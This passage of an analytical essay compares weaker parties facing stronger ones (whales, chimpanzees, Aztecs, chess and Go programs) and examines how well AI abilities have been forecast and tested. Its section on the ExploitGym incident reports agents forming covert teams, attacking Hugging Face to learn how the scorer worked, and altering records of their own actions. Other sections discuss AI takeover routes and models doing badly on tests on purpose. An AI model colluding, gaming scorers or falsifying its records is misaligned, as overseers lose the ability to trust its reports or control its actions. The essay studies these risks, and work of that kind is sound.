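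Some species have recovered because people decided to help them. The number of wild tigers rose from about 3,200 in 2010 to about 5,700 in 2025. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) reports opposite trends in two kinds of gorilla. Mountain gorillas had fallen below 620 in the 1980s and have increased since, thanks to intensive conservation. Eastern lowland gorillas have declined by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, because of poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. The difference depended on what the people around them did, not on mountain gorillas outwitting anyone.

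### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, uses mothers and babies to argue that the more intelligent party does not always get its way. A baby is much less intelligent than its mother, but it determines when she sleeps and can make her stop whatever she is doing. In 2025, Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would keep caring about people after it surpassed them.

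A mother's care for her baby is enough to refute "always", but it is weak evidence of how often a weaker party can expect such treatment. A mother shares half her baby's genes, and millions of years of natural selection have shaped her to respond to its crying. Developers would have to produce the same devotion in a machine deliberately, and find out whether they had succeeded while they could still correct it.

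The baby's control is also limited. It can make its mother come, but it cannot stop her from having it vaccinated, and it does not know what a vaccine is. She acts on her own judgement of what is good for it. Conitzer excludes this kind of care from his memoirs because he is asking how ants could get what they want by their own concepts. People who copied Hinton's model might be safe and well looked after, but they would have handed over many of the decisions Russell hopes they can keep.

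## How weaker parties have fared against stronger ones

Mountain gorillas and human babies do well because somebody stronger looks after them. Weaker parties have also sometimes helped themselves, either by learning to cope with an ability they had not foreseen or by making up for lesser ability with greater numbers or more material.

### Sperm whales and rowing boats

In the nineteenth century, American whalers hunted sperm whales from rowing boats with hand-thrown harpoons. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell, in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers* (2021), used the whalers' logbooks to find out how quickly whales in the North Pacific learned to escape. These cover 77,749 days of searching, and the crews saw sperm whales on 2,405 of them. On average across regions, the number of whales harpooned per day with a sighting fell by about 58% over roughly the first 2.4 years after whales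 were first sighted in a region, then levelled off.

The first crews to arrive do not appear to have been more skilled than later ones. When they hunted in other oceans, they caught about as many whales per sighting day (0.80) as crews who reached the new grounds five to nine years after the first sighting (0.77). The possibility that they killed the easiest whales first also doesn't explain how quickly the crews' success fell. Even the best-fitting version of this explanation predicts too slow a fall, and it requires that crews harpooned 2.2% of the whales every time they saw them and the rest only 1.6% of the time.

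The remaining possible cause is learning. Female sperm whales and their young live in family units of about ten, and two units usually travel together for a week or two. Whitehead and colleagues estimated that whalers had a 0.0313% chance of sighting a given group on a given day. If each unit learned only from its own encounters, the fraction with experience after *T* years would be 1 − e^(−0.114*T*), or about 24% after 2.4 years. If an inexperienced unit could also copy an experienced one travelling beside it, the fraction of groups that knew what to do would be 1 − e^(−0.237*T*), or about 43% after the same period. The model with copying fitted the records best, but it explained only about 40% of the variation, and the researchers acknowledge that several of the other causes together might also produce a steep fall.

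When killer whales, their most dangerous natural enemy, attack, sperm whales gather at the surface in a slow-moving group and fight back with their jaws and tails. This defense helped whalers, who were slow and could not go underwater, so the whales had to learn, among other things, to stop using it against them. Whalers wrote that the whales began fleeing upwind, warning each other, and sometimes attacking the boats.

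Sperm whales learned to escape whalers by swimming upwind, without understanding harpoons or knowing where the boats came from. But hunts lasted for hours, many whales got away, and the survivors soon met other whales, which gave them a chance to learn from one another. The defence also worked only while the whalers were slow. From the 1860s, the Norwegian whaler Svend Foyn developed a cannon that fired exploding harpoons from a steam-powered boat, and swimming upwind gave whales little protection against it. Whalers killed roughly 300,000 sperm whales in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and about 760,000 in the twentieth. The killing largely ended after demand for whale oil had fallen and governments agreed to a ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986.

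### Chimpanzees and snares

The chimpanzees of Bossou in Guinea live very close to villages where people hunt with snares, yet researchers have reported very few snare injuries among them. *Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees* (Ohashi and Matsuzawa, 2011) describes six attempts by the chimpanzees to break or disarm a snare, two of which succeeded. The five animals involved were all males, from juveniles to adults, and Ohashi and Matsuzawa suggest that the skill passed from one chimpanzee to another. *A Wild Chimpanzee Uses a Stick to Disable a Snare at Bossou* (Sugiyama and Humle, 2011) reports another case.

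Ohashi and Matsuzawa think this behaviour must help explain why injuries are so rare. It may, but seven attempts are not many, and their team also removes snares from the forest. Chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda have fared worse. According to Projeto GAP's *Africa: Snare removal program supports chimpanzee conservation*, chimpanzees there have lost fingers, toes and sometimes whole hands or feet to snares, and researchers started a programme to remove the snares in 2011.

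A snare is an unusually easy invention for the weaker side to study because it stays where the hunter left it, a chimpanzee can see how it moves, and when it catches one animal, the others can learn from what happened. The Bossou chimpanzees could not learn in this way about the respiratory epidemic that killed five of them in 2003.

### The conquistadors as precedents

Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), argues from three cases that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. People who doubt that a takeover is possible often assume otherwise. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards and overthrew the Aztec empire within three years. Francisco Pizarro, with fewer men, did much the same to the Incas in the 1530s. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around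 the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their opponents could defend against their weapons. Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, and they did most of their fighting with swords.

Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey him. The conqueror wins a small battle, gains the losers or their enemies as allies, and uses them in the next battle. By Kokotajlo's figure, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army while he was still fighting the Aztecs. An AI that started in one laboratory could in principle gain power the same way, through human followers and without miraculous technology.

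Historians agree on the importance of native allies in the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. According to *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021), the invasion would have been impossible without native help, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, local knowledge and a place to retreat to. Library Journal's review of Stefan Rinke's *Conquistadors and Aztecs* puts the total number of allies in the hundreds of thousands. According to a review on the history website Not Even Past, Matthew Restall, a leading historian of the conquest, thinks the Tlaxcalans planned a massacre at the city of Cholula.

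A large coalition, rather than 500 Spaniards alone, defeated the empire, and the 500 ended up in charge of it. This makes the precedent less astonishing, but in one way more worrying. The Tlaxcalans were experienced politicians who pursued a sensible aim, the defeat of an old enemy, and achieved it. Carballo explains that a victorious city in their part of the world usually demanded taxes and left its subjects to run their own affairs. The Spanish intended to govern directly. The Tlaxcalans could see what Spanish swords did, but they had no experience of the imperial rule they were helping Spain establish.

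In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall attributes the conquistadors' success mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel swords. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. He plays down guns, which were scarce and useless when the powder got damp, though a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thought this part of his argument was weaker. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new emperor. Neither side understood the disease, and the Spaniards had not planned its spread.

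Disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. But he took ports and left the great inland empires alone, and he too had local forces on his side. His success shows that a small, mobile force can seize valuable points from much richer opponents, a more modest lesson than the one from Mexico.

Kokotajlo chose famous successes. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and mentions early attempts to conquer Yucatán and an expedition into Amazonia. The conquests therefore show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

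### How fast the Aztecs learned

*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) finds little evidence that the Aztecs ever seriously believed Cortés was a returning god, which is the popular explanation for why they were helpless against him. The story seems to date from decades after the conquest, when educated descendants of the Aztec elite wanted to know why their families had not seen the disaster coming.

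The Aztecs took practical steps to learn about the Spanish. After the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, the emperor Moctezuma had people watch the sea. When Cortés landed, court painters recorded the numbers of his men, horses and boats, and messengers then reported on every stage of his march. Moctezuma also asked priests and scholars to search their books and traditions for any mention of such people. They found none, but one man correctly said that the first explorers had come only to scout the route and that others would follow.

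Once the fighting started, Aztec warriors worked out countermeasures in months:

- They made extra-long spears to bring down horsemen.
- Canoe crews learned to zigzag so that gunners could not aim at them.
- They lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them.
- They opened a dike to trap the Spaniards on an island.
- They put captured lances to use at once. When they captured a cannon, they saw that they had neither the powder nor the skill to fire it, and sank it in the lake.

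In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing between 400 and 600 of them and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. If the war had ended then, people might cite it as proof that numbers and quick learning can beat better technology. But Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, and ships kept arriving. By the following April he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 guns, in addition to his allies. The city fell in August 1521.

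Townsend thinks that Cortés could easily have lost, but that some European expedition was bound to win eventually. The Aztecs could copy a spear in a few weeks, but not iron-working, ocean-going ships or the printed books that spread news of Mexico around Europe. In July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels, while the Aztecs still had no settled word for the Spaniards. The ships also determined whether Cortés's allies stayed with him. Many left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards late in the war. By Cortés's account, they came back after another ship had landed with powder and crossbows.

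Historians disagree about how inevitable the Spanish conquest was. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books that he says move away from explanations based on technology and disease. In one, R. Alan Covey describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, four decades after Pizarro arrived. So the weaker side could keep learning if it survived the first attack and had somewhere to retreat to.

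Japan had more time and used it better. American warships forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853, and the Japanese could not have stopped them. By 1905 Japan had a modern navy and had defeated Russia. But the Americans had come mainly to demand access to ports, several rival powers were willing to sell Japan ships and send instructors, and the Japanese had half a century to catch up. Townsend finds it unbelievable that the Aztecs could have done something similar with better luck.

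An AI might leave its opponents less time than Cortés did, or more if people caught an early attempt. Either way, the Aztecs' experience is discouraging for anyone planning to watch the newcomer carefully and respond. Moctezuma's excellent intelligence service reported how many horses the Spanish had, but did not tell him how many more ships could come.

### What an Elo gap means

Chess gives much better measurements than war of what a player can achieve through ability alone, because players can play the same position thousands of times. Wars are rare and confusing, and nobody can rerun one with a single thing changed.

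Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and Vinding cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would be rated about 3600. The Elo formula gives a player 718 points behind an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)), or about 1.6%, per game, which is equivalent to about three draws and no wins in a hundred games.

Vinding instead concludes from the same numbers that, at least in chess, the human range is very wide and the best humans are near the top of what is possible. An early beginner is rated around 300, about 2,600 points below Carlsen, who is only about 700 points below perfect play. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating Kasparov. This contradicts a popular picture in which the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on a scale of intelligence,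 with AI soon to be hundreds of points above both.

The weaker players would still lose almost every game, even though the gap on the rating scale is short. The estimated ceiling of 3600 is rough, because the strongest programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, not against people. It also applies only to chess, in which good defence usually leads to a draw and nobody can invent a new piece. Nothing comparable is known about the ceiling for designing weapons or persuading people.

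### Chess without a queen

Extra material might let a weaker player overcome a gap in skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind beat Stockfish in 2017, and concludes that superintelligence "is not omnipotence". It rates AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 Elo points, so losing its queen should reduce AlphaZero's strength by some 2,000 points, to 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then be 1,000 points ahead and could expect to score 99.7%.

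The conclusion is surely right, but the arithmetic is doubtful. A pawn's value in Elo points depends on who is playing and how long they have to think, so one can't just add up ten of them. AlphaZero had also never trained for such games. Volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, have since trained versions on games that start with the piece missing, with a search that allows for an opponent who makes mistakes. These versions therefore avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, whereas a program built to face an equal would assume perfect replies and evaluate every position as lost.

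The version that starts without its queen beats most club players in fast games and has beaten some much stronger players, which a program of real 1500 strength could not do. Grandmasters with plenty of time should still beat it. The version that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. The post's own method would have predicted this. A knight is worth about three pawns, or 600 points, which lowers the program's rating from 3500 to 2900. That is still 400 points above the grandmaster's rating, which gives the program an expected score of 91%.

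A large enough advantage in resources can beat superhuman skill, but a smaller one often can't. How large it must be depends on how much time the weaker party has. A chess grandmaster with an extra queen and an hour to play can trade pieces until the position is so simple that the engine's superior skill no longer matters, but with three minutes the grandmaster may blunder first.

A defender who wanted to copy the grandmaster would need to know which resources give an advantage like that of an extra queen. In chess, everyone agrees on what the pieces are worth, and the pieces cannot change sides. The Aztecs began with a quarter of a million people in their capital against about 500 Spaniards, which looks like an advantage worth several queens, but much of the surrounding population then joined the Spaniards.

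The post also argues that superhuman play need not be mysterious. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people have used for centuries, and experts can see the point of most of its moves. Its main lessons for human players were to push the pawn on the edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns. This is good evidence that a stronger player may win by doing familiar things better. But chess is a small domain that people had already studied for centuries. One reader replied that Go looks different, and that comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go in order of richness leads to a less reassuring conclusion. Go programs did change human play more. For example, professionals now routinely invade a corner early in the game, which teachers used to warn against.

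### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Go also supplies the best example of a weaker player beating a much stronger one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, by having it play that copy repeatedly. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

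Amateurs can easily beat the attacking program at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. A player captures a group in Go by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo seems to misjudge whether ring-shaped groups are safe, and it ignores the threat until it can no longer save the stones. A human beginner would often see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

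Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to fix the weakness. Each defence did well against the attacks it was designed to stop, so the researchers trained new attackers against the improved programs:

| Defence | What it involved | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known traps | KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
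| Repeated attack and retraining | Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve | 81% |
| A different design | A new program built on another type of neural network | 78% |

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a superhuman AI will have weaknesses that people can use. Elo measures a player's average strength, which is a poor guide to the worst mistake the player can be led into. KataGo earned its rating against opponents who were trying to play good Go and had no reason to build strange rings of stones.

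But the attackers had advantages that a human defender might not get. They knew the rules, they had a copy of their opponent that did not learn from its defeats, and they could lose millions of practice games without harm. People might have similar advantages with an early version of an AI if they kept it in a closed environment and tested it repeatedly before anyone gave it power. Against a system already operating in the world, they would have to find the equivalent of the ring when losing has real consequences.

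All three repaired programs were superhuman and their designers knew that attacks were coming, yet new attackers still beat them in most games. An AI could have the same advantage over human defenders that these attackers had over KataGo if it could practise as freely against a copy of the humans' defence, such as a security system or a program that monitors other AIs.

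## How well new AI abilities have been foreseen

The researchers who attacked KataGo knew what game it played and roughly how well, but people planning for future AI have to guess both what it will be able to do and how well. They can forecast the general level of ability AI will reach by a given year, when a system will first manage a particular task, or what method it will use. So far, forecasters have done best on the general level and worst on methods.

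### The general level of ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model.

The best score has risen steadily since 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated the rate at about 15 points a year. Adding 13 months of growth at that rate to GPT-5's score gives a forecast of about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual figure.

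The same method would have failed a few years earlier. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at roughly 8 points a year. A forecaster who extended that rate from GPT-4 would have expected about 154 by September 2026, which is 13 points too low. The method fails when the trend changes, and a forecaster can't tell from the trend itself when that will happen.

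Even an accurate forecast of the index would be of limited use to a defender, because a score of 167 doesn't show which computer systems an AI could break into or whether it could talk a guard into opening a door.

### Forecasts with dates

AI has often reached a given test score earlier than forecasters predicted. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them. Forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

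A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability they gave to what later happened on four tests of AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
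| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' four errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models raised all four results. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this overstates how badly they did because the results were not independent.

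They overestimated progress in at least one technology, however. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions whose answers are now known, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which are easy to predict this way. Combined forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but still no better than the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought long-term disasters were, so a planner can't use that accuracy to decide whom to believe about extinction.

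People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in the field. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
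|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
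| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters missed by the most on the hacking benchmark, which matters more to a defender than most of the others. Epoch AI suggests that some ignored the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on such a test. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They correctly expected higher ratings for hacking and for the ability to act without supervision.

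Experts surveyed in late 2025 underestimated how soon AI would solve the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Solving two more than those models combined is still progress, but it is a weaker result than reaching the 2030 forecast five years early suggests.

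The panel later forecast the time horizon of AI systems, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds a given share of the time. In spring 2026 the longest horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

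The same experts thought an eight-hour horizon would probably take until 2030. If the horizon doubled every six months from 3 hours and 6 minutes, it would reach eight hours in a little over eight months. The experts may still be right, but only if progress slows enough to delay that until about 2030.

### Fast in mathematics, slow at parties

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, came third in the survey of 421 people. In January 2026 she made ten predictions for the year about particular tasks. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%. She assessed the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

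AI had advanced in mathematics well beyond her predictions. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and others had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check. But she knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for a hundred guests. She had given an 80% chance that one would organise a birthday party for about 20, and every skill this needed seemed to exist already, but she was not sure that any had done it.

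Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that abilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This is truer of mathematics and hacking than of catering.

Scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly from almost nothing. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.50%. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software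 that connects a model to a test.

This rise shows that a score near zero gives little reassurance about the next six months. It does not show that forecasters were wrong, because a low score in March was not a prediction about September. The benchmark was also new, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

### Methods nobody had in mind

An evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a clock circuit made a radio instead, an old example of a correct goal reached by an unexpected method. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that some of the successful circuits produced the required repeating signal by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, rather than generating it themselves.

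Bird and Layzell had scored the output without specifying where it should come from, and their algorithm used part of the laboratory that they had not considered part of the experiment. Once they traced the signal, they could explain it, because engineers had understood radio for a century. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was cognitive uncontainability, but not the strong kind.

A much more serious surprise came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to attack software through a particular flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company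 that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR employees, one of them Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had got wrong beforehand:

| What Cotra had expected | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| A few agents had broken out separately, or one had created some helpers | About 1,200 separate agents had formed large teams |
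| Reports of agents "leaving notes" were probably garbled | Agents had set up several places to exchange messages |
| The agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers | Most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| *(not something she had looked for)* | Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others |
| Agents would not go to great lengths to hide misbehaviour | Many studied how to alter the records of their own actions |

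About 7% of the records METR examined partly misrepresented what an agent had done. These alterations were small, and METR saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite older records.

The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and many were looking for ways to defeat that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. To predict the attack on Hugging Face in detail, an evaluator would therefore have had to predict this false belief as well as their clever plan.

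Researchers had foreseen some of this in general terms. They already knew of single agents that edited tests or opened answer files, and Arbital had long warned that an agent blocked from one route to its goal would look for another. People also work in teams, send messages and break into computers. The incident is therefore good evidence that a list of threats can miss a combination of familiar methods, but little evidence about methods that depend on facts unknown to people.

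There are some reasons for caution about the details. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also did not include everything done by the agents they were investigating. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says these cuts did not affect its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own account on the same day. METR's team had not seen that account in advance and did not check its claims.

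Cotra then predicted that within about six months, AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that this could grow into a takeover of the company and eventually of much more. A reader asked what the mechanism would be, listed possibilities from nanotechnology to a sudden robot coup, and doubted that most would be available so soon. Cotra's route begins with computer systems that AI agents already use, so it is easier to check than most stories about takeover. Her five surprises are still a reason not to build a defence around that route alone.

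### Was it careless testing?

Some people attribute the Hugging Face incident more to OpenAI's conduct than to AI itself. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the experiments reckless. Millions of programmers use AI agents every day with few problems, he argues, but OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them in poorly contained environments. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

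In Newport's view, nobody needed to foresee the message boards or the interest in the scorer. Someone who puts untested cars on a motorway can expect a crash without knowing which car will hit which barrier, and a good fence would stop all of them. A reader of Cotra's essay made the same point more bluntly, asking why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection to the Internet or each other.

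METR's report partly supports this reading. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks, because the benchmark's developers had not realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited. Better checks would have removed one cause of the trouble. The agents were also less well separated from each other than OpenAI had believed.

But carelessness explains how the agents were able to do harm better than it explains why they acted as they did. OpenAI did not tell them to form teams or alter their records. Newport compares them to a self-driving car that meets a barrier, but such a car does not seek help from other cars, as the agents did from 700 others. The incident may also be less unusual than he suggests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which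 agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Those cases could show that carelessness is common throughout the industry, that such behaviour is common in these systems, or both.

Someone would have to repeat the tests with much better isolation and working tasks to separate the two explanations. If the agents then did nothing worse than fail, Newport's account would look much stronger. If they still organised themselves whenever they could, good isolation would remain useful, but testers would know that the agents look for ways around it.

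Newport also thinks that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many technical breakthroughs away, and that larger language models won't be enough. A reader objected that AI had gone from under 2% on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it completely within a few months. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% is the fairer score to compare with earlier models. Another reader called benchmarks tidy tests of knowledge. Newport could accept the scores and still be right about superintelligence, but his forecast is hard to check against them because he gives no date and doesn't say which breakthroughs are missing.

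### Abilities nobody thought to test

AI companies usually test new models for dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that such tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't find a way to elicit.

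In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a model's results depend on the software around it.

Companies hope that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning. For example, a model might learn to find simple flaws in software well before it could attack a power station. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the gap may be too short for scheduled tests to catch, or may not exist, because a single improvement could produce both abilities at once.

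Testers also have to think of an ability before they can look for it. A language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological danger that no expert had considered, so there would be no test for it. Developers sometimes train a model on examples to bring out a hidden skill, but nobody has examples of a technique that no human has discovered. A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose.

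Barnett and Thiergart think testers could, at least in principle, assess the risk of people misusing a model. Testers would have to be better than criminals at getting the model to do dangerous work, and having access that criminals lack might make this possible. The risk from an AI acting for itself is harder to assess, because the AI might use abilities that neither testers nor criminals had found.

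ExploitGym shows how a test can miss an ability. It measured whether an agent could exploit a given flaw, but had no tasks that measured how well a thousand agents could organise themselves, because OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Recording the scores more carefully would not have helped, since they did not measure teamwork.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument still leaves tests some value, since a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence that an ability is absent. But a test provides almost no evidence about an ability that nobody thought to look for.

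### Strange intelligence

Testers could fill some of these gaps if strength in one area reliably went with strength in others, but the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it doesn't. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count, so two reasonable people could rank the same minds differently.

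Human minds have been called "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities in ways that people don't. Intelligence tests illustrate the danger of treating a strange mind like a familiar one. People who score high may also have other useful skills. A language model can beat the average person on such a test, but its score doesn't show that it has those skills, because its abilities developed in a completely different way.

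Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to mistakes. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Yet critics have concluded that image-recognition programs understand nothing because researchers can make them misidentify a picture by altering it too slightly for any human to notice. A ridiculous mistake shows that a mind has a blind spot, but a defender who concludes from it that the mind is weak everywhere may be badly wrong.

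Cotra's results fit this picture well. An AI can get a perfect score at the Olympiad but may not be able to organise a birthday party, a combination that would be very odd in a human. KataGo's failure to recognise rings of stones is a similar case within a single game.

Epoch AI's survey report offers some evidence that new abilities can be anticipated. Models' scores on mathematics and ordinary computer tasks are quite strongly correlated with their scores on programming and research, perhaps because one underlying ability affects them all. If so, a high score in one area is a reason to suspect strength in another. But any two skills that improve every year will be correlated across old and new models, even if they are unrelated. The benchmarks also cover only things that people thought worth measuring, nearly all of which involve work at a computer.

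A planner should treat an AI's strength in one area as a reason to test it in others, without assuming what the tests will find. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and think this much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at practically everything. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns against waiting for an AI that thinks just like a person before preparing for one that surpasses us. An AI could become dangerous in a few areas without ever thinking just like a person.

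## When finding no danger is evidence of safety

If a company tests an AI for a dangerous ability and finds nothing, how much that should reassure us depends on whether the test would have found the ability if the AI had it. Philosophers of religion have had a similar debate for decades about whether our failure to see a reason for suffering shows that there isn't one. John Danaher (2015) connected that debate to the one about AI in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He was sympathetic to people who worry about AI and hoped to strengthen their reasoning by finding a fault in it.

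### Suffering without a visible reason

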